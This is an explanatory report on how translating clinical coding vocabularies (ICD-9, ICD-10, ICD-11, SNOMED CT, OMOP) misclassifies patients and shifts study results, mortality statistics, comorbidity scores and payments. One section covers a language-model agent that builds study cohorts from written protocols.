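Whether a lower concept belongs on the list can also depend on the definition's purpose. SNOMED CT places under heart failure some conditions that ICD-9-CM files elsewhere, for example with hypertensive heart disease. Adding the lower concepts wrongly brought 1,332 extra patients into the strict heart failure cohort. The broad definition should have included the same number of extra patients, presumably the same people, but its original ICD-9-CM list had missed them. Translation improved the broad definition by leading the team to the missing codes.

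These results come from nine definitions at one medical centre, where most codes were ICD-9-CM. A database with mostly ICD-10-CM codes might need different lists. The researchers also could not rule out that the few misplaced patients would be the most important ones in a particular study.

### When a definition survives a map

All the ambiguities that misclassified patients came from codes that were merged in translation. For type 1 diabetes, the problem was a concept that merged the type 1 and type 2 codes for diabetic coma, because the definition includes the first and excludes the second. Keeping the merged concept would let in patients with type 2, and dropping it would lose patients with type 1. The team dropped it and missed 23 patients, while the direct translation kept it and wrongly included 108.

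In general, a definition survives a map exactly when it never includes one source code and excludes another that the map merges with it. If f(x) is the target of source code x, and D is the set of codes in the definition, the condition is

whenever f(x) = f(y), either both x and y are in D or neither is.

If this holds, a search for the targets of D retrieves exactly the records whose original code was in D. If it fails for some x and y, a patient with x and a patient with y now have the same code. Any search by code selects both or neither, so it misclassifies one of them.

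The size of the damage depends on how many patients are on each side. Suppose a merged target covers *a* patients whom the definition includes and *b* patients whom it excludes. Keeping the target wrongly includes *b* patients, and dropping it misses *a*, so the smallest possible error is whichever number is lower. Selecting some of the group at random does not help, since the average error then lies between *a* and *b*. For a whole definition, the smallest possible error is the sum over all its targets:

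smallest error = Σ min(a, b)

The table works this out for an invented definition that should find 630 patients.

| Target | Patients included by the definition | Patients excluded by the definition | Better choice | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | Keep | None |
| B | 90 | 10 | Keep | 10 wrongly included |
| C | 40 | 260 | Drop | 40 missed |

Even the best list makes 50 errors, a rate of 7.9%. A program that simply keeps every target makes 270, a rate of 43%.

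The ADHD definition shows the same gap in real data. It includes the heading 314.0 but excludes 314.00, one of the codes beneath it, and both map to "Child attention deficit disorder". Among patients with ICD-9-CM codes, dropping that concept missed 19 people, while keeping it wrongly included 1,362. Hospitals cannot bill with the heading, so the team could predict that fewer patients would have it. For type 2 diabetes the choice hardly mattered, since dropping one merged concept missed 30 patients and keeping it would have wrongly included about 31.

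A patient counts towards *a* and *b* only if their place in the cohort depends on the merged code. Someone with a code for coma in type 1 diabetes will often have other type 1 codes, which are enough to put them in the cohort. Hripcsak and colleagues expected this redundancy to keep the errors small, and it helps to explain why the cohort lost only 23 of about 28,000 patients without the coma codes. A study of coma in type 1 diabetes would not have this redundancy, because every patient's inclusion would depend on the merged code.

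The rule also assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If wrongly including a patient did ten times as much harm as missing one, keeping target B would do as much harm as missing 100 patients, while dropping it would miss 90, so dropping it would become the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to codes that have no target, since they are all mapped to 0 and form one very large group. Searching for 0 would bring in so many unrelated patients that it is nearly always better to lose the few who belong. Splits are as harmless here as in the American payment lists if the definition includes all the possible targets and no excluded code shares any of them.

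An analyst with an OMOP database can avoid the rule by using the original codes for the few targets that cause trouble. This works at a hospital whose staff know its source vocabulary, but it gives up the main advantage of the shared vocabulary, which is that a single definition runs everywhere.

### Effects on study results

A researcher may not mind a few misplaced patients if the study's results stay the same. Hripcsak and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Reich, Ryan, Stang and Rocca compared concept sets in ICD-9-CM, SNOMED CT and MedDRA. They found the same kinds of ambiguity from merged codes, but the results of their studies of drugs and outcomes barely changed after mapping.

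Wu and colleagues tested their map from ICD-10-CM to phecodes on 357,728 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had codes from both an 18-month period before the US switch to ICD-10-CM and another after it. They used phecodes to find patients with a condition in the earlier period, then counted how many also had it in the later one.

| Condition | Patients in the ICD-9-CM period | Found again in the ICD-10-CM period |
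|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 65,216 | 76% |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 51,187 | 71% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 5,782 | 76% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 25,077 | 76% |
| Intestinal infection | 3,410 | 8% |

Wu and colleagues summarise the chronic disease figures as 70–75%, although three of the four are slightly higher. The shortfall of about a quarter does not measure what the map lost, because the two periods contain different visits. The infection was included as a check. Most people who had it in 2014 should not have it in 2016, so a working map should produce a low figure.

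Two of the researchers read the charts of 30 patients with chronic diseases who had dropped out, to see why. None had a relevant ICD-10-CM code in the later period. Some had received the code outside the 18 months, and others had hardly visited or had seen only a specialist in something else. The reviewers found no patient who had dropped out because of the map, but a sample of 30 can't rule out that the map caused up to about 10% of the dropouts.

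The researchers also ran a genetic study of 13,900 adults with each version of the codes. A variant already linked to heart disease had an odds ratio of 1.60 for coronary atherosclerosis with both versions. For chronic ischaemic heart disease, it was 1.56 with the old codes and 1.47 with the new ones. Like the 2012 drug studies, this suggests that a map can misplace some patients without changing a strong association.

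Differences can be much larger when two vocabularies have separate published lists. *Impact of Terminology Mapping on Population Health Cohorts IMPaCt* (Berkovich, 2017) tested matched ICD-10 and SNOMED CT lists from a public repository on 201,713 patients, against a fuller reference definition that also used test results, procedures and medicines. For diabetes, the ICD-10 list found 82.9% of the reference patients and the SNOMED CT list found 66.2%, while both excluded people without diabetes about equally well. For chronic kidney disease, the ICD-10 list found 24.2% and the SNOMED CT list 22.5%. The lists did not differ significantly for heart failure.

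Berkovich's 17-point gap for diabetes combines the effect of the maps with differences in what the lists contain, so it does not measure translation loss alone. It does show a limit of the New York study, which used the original codes as its reference standard. A list can lose almost nothing in translation and still miss a sixth of the patients because the original list already missed them.

### Nine teams and one paper

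Hripcsak's team knew which codes each definition contained, but readers of a published study often have to work out the formal definition from the prose. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently experts do this.

They chose a 2021 study of GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes drug, in patients with both type 2 diabetes and a chronic lung disease. They chose it partly because its description was so complete, with code lists, a flow chart of patient selection and a diagram of the timeline. With the study's original author, they built a reference version of the cohort in ATLAS, OHDSI's tool for writing formal definitions. They started with the 570,664 people in a US insurance claims database who had begun taking one of these drugs, and applying ten criteria left 6,196.

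The organisers then divided 54 volunteers into nine teams. Each team included someone who knew the software well and an epidemiologist or clinical expert. The teams received the paper, its supplement and a copy of ATLAS with the code lists already loaded, and had a day to build the cohort. The organisers ran all nine definitions on the same database, so the teams could differ only in how they read the logic.

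The smallest cohort had 2,159 patients, about a third of the reference, and the largest had 63,619, about ten times as many. On average, a team matched the reference on four of the ten criteria. All nine teams matched it on age and on requiring a year of earlier data. *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2021), a set of slides on the experiment, reports that every team differed from the reference on two other criteria and that all the teams were confident they had translated the paper's logic.

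Much of the trouble came from one sentence, which required at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with diabetes and lung disease in the year before treatment, based on diagnoses or on medicines dispensed. In the reference version, a lung medicine counted only if the patient also had a lung diagnosis, but some teams accepted the medicine alone. Teams also differed on whether to count the day treatment began, and one required evidence of both diseases at the same visit. Each reading is reasonable. Only 7.8% of the people who started the drug met the reference version of the lung criterion, so a looser reading could include many more.

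Every team's cohort also differed noticeably from the reference on at least two patient characteristics, and most differed on at least five. The largest differences were in lung disease, asthma and earlier use of metformin, another diabetes drug.

### Overlap and error rate

Ostropolets and colleagues measured each cohort's overlap with the reference by dividing the number of patients in both groups by the number in either. They report a median overlap of 9.4% with an interquartile range (the middle half of the values) of 15.3% to 16.2%, which cannot be right because a median always lies inside its interquartile range. The nine values in the slides are 0%, 0.8%, 9.4%, 12.8%, 15.3%, 15.3%, 16.1%, 17.2% and 35.4%, so the median is 15.3% and the quartiles are 9.4% and 16.1%. The published paper seems to have swapped the median and the lower quartile. Even with the corrected median, the typical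 team's cohort had little in common with the reference.

An overlap of 15.3% cannot be compared directly with an error rate of 0.26%, because the two measures use different scales. Suppose two cohorts of 100 patients each have 80 patients in common. The overlap is 80 of 120 distinct patients, or 67%. The error rate used in the New York study would be 40%, because it adds the 20 missing patients to the 20 extra ones and divides by 100. Overlap cannot fall below 0%, but the error rate has no upper limit and is at least 927% for the largest team cohort.

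Comparing the two studies by overlap is fairer. The hand-made list for rheumatoid arthritis, which has the highest error rate of the nine, has an overlap of 99.7%. The worst automatic translation, which added 25,151 patients, has an overlap of 28%. Only one of the nine teams had an overlap above 28%.

This does not prove that prose always loses more than codes, because the New York definitions were single lists of codes, whereas the teams had to reproduce ten criteria with time windows, all of which a patient had to meet. The experiment also used only one paper, and the teams had limited time. The reference is uncertain as well, since the original study had 4,150 patients and the version its author helped to build had 6,196. Ostropolets and colleagues suggest that differences between copies of the database may partly explain this.

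### Rebuilding a study with and without its code

Conover, Albogami and colleagues (2025) later used the same diabetes study as a test in *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*. They had the original analysis code as well as the paper, which removed most of the ambiguity of the prose. The article gives the size of their cohort of patients on the drug as 4,027 in one part and 4,315 in another, both within 4% of the original 4,150.

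In the original study, patients on these drugs had about half the risk of hospital admission for lung disease compared with patients on another class of diabetes drug (hazard ratio 0.52). Conover and colleagues obtained closely matching estimates. They got similar results when they rewrote the definitions in OHDSI's standard vocabulary, which directly tests the translation of the concept sets.

Admission rates were lower in the reproduction than in the original study. Patients on the GLP-1 drugs had 6.9 admissions per 1,000 person-years instead of 11.0, and the comparison group had 14.5 instead of 20.6. The ratio between the groups was 0.53 in the original study and 0.48 in the reproduction. If an error affects both groups to a similar degree, much of it cancels out when they are compared, but all of it remains when the purpose is to count admissions.

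Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, rebuilt 150 published studies from their descriptions, using the same databases and without looking at the findings. In 21% of them, the new study population was less than half or more than twice the size of the original. Yet the original and reproduced effect sizes correlated at 0.85, and their typical ratio was 1.0. The effects agreed about equally well whether the population sizes differed a little or a lot.

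In the most extreme cases, though, the original effect was 0.3 or 2.1 times the reproduced one. The descriptions of the patients also differed. For 17% of the characteristics that the original studies reported, such as the share of patients with a particular illness, the reproduced figure differed by more than ten percentage points. In one study of breast cancer, 97% of the original patients had a score of zero for other illnesses, compared with 12% in the reproduction, because the paper did not explain how it had modified the score.

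Wang and colleagues report that publishing the codes for a characteristic did not make it easier to reproduce. They attribute this to other details missing from the descriptions, such as the time window or whether a diagnosis had to come from a hospital. All but three of the 250 papers whose reporting they assessed required assumptions about the main parts of the design. This supports the result of the nine-team experiment, in which the teams disagreed even though they all had the codes.

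Having the analysis code makes reproducing a result more likely but does not guarantee it. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a social science study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the code reproduced the direction of a result and whether it was statistically significant in 95.7% of cases, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only a description. Figures matched to two decimal places in 76.9% of cases for teams with the code and 48.1% for the others. Some differences came from simple mistakes and others from variations in procedure.

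### AI agents that read the protocol

Software can now do some of this reading. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written study protocols into working cohorts. The model works in stages, from interpreting the protocol to choosing data sources and applying the criteria. The system records each decision so that later stages follow it.

The evaluation covered 24 protocols on four artificial databases, with two runs of each combination. To succeed, a run had to match the reference on five outputs, including the starting cohort, the final list of eligible patients and the number remaining after each criterion. Before a final revision, every version of the system received a clarification of one requirement, such as which records show that treatment had begun.

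The full system gave the model written guidance on local procedures, and software selected the parts that applied to each stage. In the three harder databases, this system succeeded in 137 of 144 runs (95.1%). When the model instead received the results of a text search of the same guidance, it succeeded in 87 runs (60.4%). With only a description of the database's structure, it never succeeded. In the easiest database, the first two methods performed almost equally well, with the full system succeeding in 44 of 48 runs and text search in 45.

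The protocol leaves out some information the model needs, because hospitals have their own conventions about which of several similar tables to use and which date counts as the start of treatment. Ostropolets and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment by giving every team the same standard database and code lists. Li and colleagues' result suggests that an AI agent can handle these conventions if someone has written them down and supplies them at the right point.

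The tests also show that a query can run without errors and still select the wrong patients. In a database with 1,024 tables, an adapted version of HealthFlow, an older system, ran without errors in 41 of 48 attempts but produced a fully correct set of outputs only once. In 23 of those 41 runs, it returned an empty cohort although the correct one had patients. An empty cohort is easier to notice than a plausible cohort of the wrong patients.

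Li and colleagues built the databases, the reference answers and the winning system, and the rival systems were adaptations, so the winning system's margin over them is less certain than the comparison between the two ways of supplying guidance. Across all four databases, clarification turned 19 of the full system's failures into successes, but it also turned 11 successes into failures.

### The same definition in another database or a later year

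A formal definition can still find different patients when it is run on another database, even though it removes the ambiguity of prose. In their 2026 survey, Ostropolets and colleagues collected the codes used in 22 databases after conversion to OHDSI's standard vocabulary. Of 742,337 distinct codes, 36% appeared in only one database and 95 codes appeared in all 22.

Some of the unusual codes had many records. The SNOMED CT concept "Temperature" had 1.3 billion records but appeared in only two databases, while "Body temperature", from the laboratory vocabulary LOINC, had 34 million records in nine. A study that searched for only one of these concepts would find no temperatures at most sites, even if every source code had an exact match. Diagnoses varied least because OHDSI has worked on them the longest, so results for measurements or medicines may be worse than the New York results.

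Conover and colleagues ran their definitions on five other databases. Across these and the original database, which now included more years of data, the rate of hospital admissions for lung disease among patients on the GLP-1 drugs ranged from about 5 to 43 per 1,000 person-years. The researchers suggest that the rates varied because of differences in the populations, in how the databases record care and in the care itself, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The combined results still favoured the GLP-1 drugs, though less strongly than the original study did.

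A definition can also start selecting different patients when nobody has edited it. Concept sets often include everything below a chosen concept, so when SNOMED International rearranges the hierarchy, the same concept set can produce a different list of codes. Updates to OHDSI's vocabulary can also move a code from one database table to another, so an existing search of the first table will miss it. OHDSI now lets users download older versions of the vocabulary and compare them, and its members have built tools that show how an update affects a definition.

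The change is sometimes an improvement. After one round of maintenance, Berkovich's SNOMED CT list found 68.3% of diabetes patients, up from 66.2%, while its results for kidney disease and heart failure stayed the same. However, a hospital that follows its diabetes patients over time would see about 3% more of them, even if nobody had newly developed diabetes.

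## What happens to performance measures when the classification changes?

Governments and hospitals judge their performance partly by counting coded cases, such as deaths from a disease or patients with a complication. Coding errors that cancel out when a study compares two groups of patients do not cancel out between years that used different classifications. For example, the US government's health goals for 2010 used death statistics to track heart disease, cancer, infant mortality and diabetes, but the country changed the classification behind those statistics in 1999. Anyone comparing 1998 with 1999 has to work out how much of any change is due to the new classification.

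### The comparability ratio

The most direct way to separate the two is to code the same cases under both classifications. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did this with 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's deaths. Each certificate already had an ICD-9 code for the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. The team added an ICD-10 code and calculated a comparability ratio for each cause:

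comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old one

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 50,526 ÷ 72,371, or 0.698. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives an estimate of 64,144 deaths if coders had already been using ICD-10. Compared with that estimate, deaths fell by 0.7% in 1999. A health department with a target of cutting these deaths by a quarter would have met it in a single year on the recorded figures, with almost no change in how many people died.

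The cause was a rule for choosing between conditions, which a map between the two code lists would not have shown. Doctors often write several conditions on a certificate, and WHO's rules determine which one counts as the cause of death. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so if a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, the death now usually counts as a stroke.

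Other ratios moved for a mixture of reasons.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.70 | Pneumonia gives way to more of the conditions that can cause it |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.19 | It takes priority over pneumonia and now includes septic shock |
| Kidney disease | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.23 | It now includes end-stage renal disease |
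| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 | It now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 17,051 | 14,539 | 0.85 | The certificate must make clear that the vehicle was a motor vehicle |
| Falls | 6,152 | 5,173 | 0.84 | Coders no longer assume that a fall caused an unexplained fracture |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 1.00 | Almost no change |

These shifts also changed the ranking of causes. In 1996, Alzheimer's disease was outside the ten leading causes of death under ICD-9 but eighth under ICD-10, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten. Some changes depended on a single national decision. American officials later chose to count any vehicle accident on a highway or road as a motor vehicle accident, which raised the comparability ratio for that category from 0.85 to 0.98.

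A category can have a ratio of 1 and still be affected, because deaths moving in can balance deaths moving out. Kidney cancer had exactly 9,521 deaths under each revision. If these had been the same deaths, the ratio's standard error would have been zero, but the published value is 0.0022, which implies that roughly 200 deaths moved in each direction. The national total is safe to compare across the change, but the lists of individual patients would differ.

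### Why a ratio goes out of date

A comparability ratio depends on the mix of cases in the year used to calculate it. Nearly all the deaths that the new classification added to Alzheimer's disease came from one ICD-9 code, presenile dementia, which included certificates that mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia". Doctors wrote that term increasingly often in the late 1990s, so deaths under that code grew faster than deaths already counted as Alzheimer's. The last column of the table below divides the sum of the two categories by the Alzheimer's deaths.

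| Year | Alzheimer's disease (ICD-9) | Presenile dementia (ICD-9) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 1.61 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 1.69 |

Applying the official 1996 ratio (1.5536) to the 1998 deaths gives about 35,300, but the better estimate is about 38,400. Someone who used the older ratio would see a rise of nearly 9% in 1999 even if nothing had changed. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the right ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. They also advise caution in applying national ratios to a single state, age group or race, because the mix of causes may differ.

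### Jumps in hospital data in 2015

Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of Medicare inpatient data from 2012 to 2015 that found sudden changes in how often hospitals recorded certain diseases in the last quarter of 2015, just after the move to ICD-10-CM. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. The true rates of these conditions are unlikely to have changed that much nationwide in one quarter, so most of the difference probably came from the codes or how coders used them.

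These jumps are weaker evidence than comparability ratios because the patients before and after the switch are different. The jumps may also have several causes, including differences between the categories, mistakes by coders new to the system, and better recording. Kusnoor and colleagues note that studies of the switch generally did not establish which of these was responsible.

The switch did not disrupt every measure. In a random sample of a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, diagnoses of 34 chronic conditions were largely consistent across the switch, though recorded rates of Alzheimer's disease rose and those of HIV and arthritis fell. Another study used codes to identify seriously ill older people in 2014 and 2016, and found no significant difference between the two groups in costs, use of care or deaths. A broad definition of serious illness can include many codes,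 which makes it less sensitive to a change in one of them.

### Lebanon's deaths in ICD-10 and ICD-11

The move to ICD-11 is causing the same kind of problem. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026), in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10*, analysed 21,938 hospital deaths in Lebanon in 2022 under both revisions. They found 3.4 deaths from noncommunicable diseases for every death from communicable diseases under ICD-10, but 2.3 under ICD-11. The world average in the study is 4. Governments use this ratio to describe a country's health needs.

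| Group | ICD-10 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 4,084 | 3,982 |
| Noncommunicable diseases | 14,039 | 9,059 |
| Injuries | 869 | 1,044 |
| Ill-defined causes | 2,781 | 7,347 |
| Invalid or missing code | 165 | 506 |

The ratio fell because about 5,000 deaths moved out of the noncommunicable group, mostly into the ill-defined one, while the number of communicable deaths barely changed. Figures from Harb and colleagues suggest that one diagnosis, unspecified cardiac arrest, explains most of the change in the country's profile, which they call perplexing. It accounts for about 3,500 deaths in ICD-10 and 3,700 in ICD-11. These deaths count as noncommunicable in ICD-10, which places the diagnosis among diseases of the circulatory system, but as ill-defined in ICD-11, which places it among symptoms and signs. Moving the 3,700 deaths back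 to the noncommunicable group would raise the ICD-11 ratio from 2.3 to about 3.2.

A mapper would grade the two codes as an exact match, but the total changes because the diagnosis has a different parent in the new classification, and the statistic adds up everything under the parent.

Other differences seem to come from the software. Different programs chose the underlying cause for ICD-10 and ICD-11, and the ICD-11 program worked from written descriptions of the conditions. Lung cancer deaths fell from 732 to 250, while about 330 deaths appeared under laceration of the lung, which was not among the 20 most common ill-defined causes in ICD-10. This suggests that the program misread some descriptions. The tool that produced the final tables also rejected many postcoordinated codes as invalid. When the team kept the full ICD-11 codes, diabetes deaths dropped from 379 to 90, because many patients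 had diabetes with a complication and the tool could not read the combined codes.

*Applying an ICD-10 to ICD-11 mapping tool to identify causes of death* reports that WHO's tables provided an ICD-11 code for 99.5% of adult deaths in the Canadian province of Alberta. Even with that coverage, the totals for each group of causes could change.

Before Canada decides whether to adopt ICD-11, the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) is assessing how the change would affect government data systems and the health indicators CIHI uses to compare the performance of health systems, according to its *ICD-11 progress reports*. CIHI's *Assessing ICD-11 Implementation in Canada* describes maps in both directions between the Canadian version of ICD-10 and ICD-11. The backward map, which starts from 14,652 ICD-11 codes and links them to the Canadian ICD-10, is meant to show the effects on indicators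 and on case mix, the measure of how complex a hospital's patients are.

Some indicators, such as the first national counts of prediabetes subtypes, will have no comparable earlier data. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICD-11 and diabetes* that ICD-10 recorded prediabetes only as an abnormal test result, while ICD-11 gives it its own category with two subtypes.

### Rebuilding the Charlson score

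Hospitals with sicker patients usually have more deaths, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how ill the patients were. A common tool for this, the Charlson comorbidity index, gives points for each of 17 conditions, such as dementia or kidney disease. A higher total predicts a higher risk of dying within a year. The original index came from reading patients' charts, but analysts now calculate it from lists of codes, so they have to rebuild it whenever the vocabulary changes.

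In *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022) rebuilt the index in SNOMED CT. They converted the existing ICD code lists, converted the result back to find codes that did not match, and had clinical experts decide how to handle each mismatch. They then calculated the ICD and SNOMED CT versions for hospital patients in two large US insurance databases, using 2013 data for ICD-9-CM and 2018 data for ICD-10-CM.

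The total score hardly changed. The average in the Medicaid database in 2013 was 3.75 with the SNOMED CT lists and 3.60 with the ICD lists. The two versions predicted death within a year about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the SNOMED CT version scored between 0.725 and 0.789 and the ICD version between 0.723 and 0.787.

The individual conditions were less stable. Of 5,348 ICD code mappings, 700 (13.1%) were inconsistent between the two versions, mostly because SNOMED CT merged several ICD codes. The experts kept some of the extra codes because they were clinically relevant, so the new lists may be better for some conditions. The table shows the share of Medicaid patients with dementia or with complicated diabetes.

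| Condition and year | ICD lists | SNOMED CT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 2013 | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Dementia, 2018 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications, 2013 | 16.5% | 20.3% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications, 2018 | 22.7% | 25.2% |

Dementia rose between the two years under the ICD lists and fell under the SNOMED CT lists. The patients in 2018 were also younger on average, so neither trend is good evidence of a change in how common dementia is. An official with only one of the two versions could not tell that the direction depended on the lists. The total score differs much less between the versions because each condition contributes only a few points and most patients have the same conditions under both.

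The results for ICD-11 were less reassuring. Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, converted the diagnoses of patients at a Boston hospital to ICD-11 and gave each ICD-11 code the Charlson condition of the older codes that mapped to it. The average Charlson score rose from 1.78 to 1.92 for patients originally coded in ICD-10-CM, and from 1.37 to 1.63 for those coded in ICD-9-CM. The Elixhauser index, a similar score with 30 conditions, rose from 5.40 to 7.39 in the ICD-9-CM group.

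A likely reason is that an ICD-11 code can combine a code that earns points with one that does not, so every patient with the ICD-11 code gets the points. If one hospital moved to ICD-11 before its neighbours, its patients would appear sicker, and the same number of deaths would look like better performance.

Nikiema's team also recalculated the weights by estimating how strongly each condition predicted death, first with the ICD-10-CM codes and then with the ICD-11 codes for the same patients. The two sets of weights should have been similar if translation had kept the conditions intact. The rank correlation between them was only 0.312 for Charlson and −0.105 for Elixhauser, and neither differed significantly from zero.

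This does not prove that the weights are unrelated. With 17 conditions, a correlation of 0.312 is consistent with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. The method also drops conditions that add little to the prediction, so a small change in the data can remove a condition from one set of weights and leave it in the other. The study covered only the 78% of hospital stays whose codes could all be converted. Still, the SNOMED CT version offers a useful contrast, since Fortin's team kept the published points and had experts check the lists, while Nikiema's team converted most codes automatically and let the points change.

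*Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* (Walker, Hennessy and colleagues, 2012) examined the effect in routine use of Canada's earlier move from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CA, comparing the year before the switch with the year after in nine provinces. The average Charlson score went from 0.64 to 0.63. But the share of patients with at least one Charlson condition fell from 34.9% to 30.8% in New Brunswick and rose from 28.5% to 29.8% in Saskatchewan. It fell from 36.5% to 27.3% in one group of smaller hospitals and rose from 35.4% to 37.5% in the busiest hospitals. A national average can therefore stay almost the same while comparisons between hospitals, the usual purpose of the score, change considerably.

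### Maps for meaning and maps for payment

A map that is good for describing patients can be bad for paying hospitals. Suppose a new code covers both the simple and complex versions of an operation, which the old vocabulary kept separate. The insurer used to pay $5,000 for the simple version and $9,000 for the complex one, so a hospital that did 80 simple operations and 20 complex ones received $580,000.

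When one new code replaces two old ones, a map meant to preserve meaning should list both old codes as possible matches, but a payment program has to set one price. Suppose a hospital performs 80 simple operations priced at $5,000 and 20 complex ones priced at $9,000, all recorded under the new code. The correct total is $580,000. The hospital receives $500,000 if the program always chooses the more common old code, and $900,000 if it always chooses the other. A single price of $5,800 would keep the total right, but it is wrong for both operations, and a hospital that specialised in the complex one would receive $3,200 too little each time.

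The American agencies published a billing version alongside the General Equivalence Mappings so that payers could process new claims with rules written for the old codes. The billing version can keep payments close to their old level even when it assigns a patient the wrong old diagnosis, provided the right and wrong diagnoses have the same price. Researchers who use it to find patients can therefore select people on the basis of a wrong diagnosis.

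### When payment changes the coding

A measure can shift even with a perfect map between the old and new classifications if people change how they code. In October 2007 Medicare began sorting hospital stays into finer payment groups, which paid more when a patient had a serious additional illness. The average severity recorded in claims then rose. Medicare's officials concluded that part of the rise came from fuller documentation and coding, not sicker patients, and the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 required the programme to recover $11 billion from hospitals. The hospitals were not necessarily dishonest, since many of the extra diagnoses were probably real ones that nobody previously had a reason to record.

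The Canadian data may contain a milder version of this effect. The average number of diagnoses per hospital visit fell in four provinces after the switch to ICD-10-CA and changed little in the other five. Walker and colleagues suggest that funding may be part of the reason, because some provinces use diagnoses to allocate money to hospitals and others use only the age and sex of the population. They could not test this, since the provinces' funding rules are hard to trace. Workload is another explanation. Alberta gave coders 30 minutes per chart and told them to concentrate on common conditions, so minor ones disappeared from the data.

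Coding also leaves room for judgment that affects payment. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a consulting firm's review of more than 30,000 Maryland hospital records from the first nine months of ICD-10-CM. In 16% of cases, the reviewers recommended changes that would have altered the patient's severity or payment group. The average change was 0.341 case-mix points, compared with 0.297 under ICD-9-CM, but the firm did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

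A comparability ratio comes from dual coding, in which coders apply two classifications to the same charts. It therefore cannot predict what doctors will write in charts once they know that a new distinction affects the hospital's income.

### The cost of dual coding

Dual coding is still the best available remedy, because it is the only one that compares the same patients under both classifications. It is also slow and expensive. The final American file, described in Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, contains 2,318,212 deaths from 1996, all but 0.9% of them coded under both revisions. Eight federal bodies contributed funds. Software coded most of the certificates but rejected about 20%, leaving more than 450,000 for people to handle. Specialists had coded only 13,703 of these by hand in time for the first report, which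 came out in May 2001, more than two years after the United States began using ICD-10 for deaths.

Coding hospital stays a second time would cost much more per case, since a coder has to read a chart instead of a one-page certificate. According to Kusnoor and colleagues, American coders took an average of 37 minutes per inpatient record in July 2016, nine months after the switch. At that speed, recoding 100,000 stays would take about 62,000 hours, or more than 30 people working full time for a year.

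Coding only a sample costs less, but it works only for common conditions. The comparability file covered 1.85 million certificates but contained only 33 syphilis deaths under ICD-9 and 21 under ICD-10. The ratio of the second count to the first is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.87. For influenza and pneumonia, the interval is 0.695 to 0.702. A health department that tracks a rare disease may therefore get no useful correction from a sample that is large enough for common conditions.

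The ratios also include any mistakes made during the second coding. Part of the fall in deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis came from errors in the software's tables, which officials planned to correct. A study that uses newly trained coders would similarly measure their inexperience along with the effects of the new classification.

*A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* notes that Canada double-coded its deaths for 1999 and Italy for 2003, while the Netherlands did not double-code when it adopted ICD-10 in 1996. Countries without double-coded data can estimate the size of the break from the yearly totals before and after the change. This needs no extra coding, but it assumes that the true number of deaths followed its earlier trend. If a severe influenza season had coincided with the American switch in 1999, analysts could not have separated the extra deaths from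 the effect of the changed pneumonia rule using yearly totals alone.

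## What never translates cleanly?

Many of the losses described so far came from hasty or outdated maps, and experts can repair those. Others recur however carefully people work, either because the two vocabularies divide the subject differently or because the record lacks a fact that the target vocabulary requires. Depending on the cause, the remedy is to add a missing code to the vocabulary or to examine the patient again for a missing fact.

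### Categories defined by what is left over

A classification must have a place for every case, including cases that fit none of its named categories. The ICD has two kinds of residual category for this. "Other specified" is for a condition that the doctor named but the list does not, and "unspecified" is for a record with too little detail to choose. In 1998 Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, set out requirements for good vocabularies, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* still uses the list to explain the design of SNOMED CT. One requirement is to have no "other" categories, because they have no definition of their own. If P is the broad category and C₁ to Cₙ are the named categories inside it, then

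other = P − (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

When editors add a named category, "other" loses those cases, although its code and title stay the same. Cimino calls this semantic drift.

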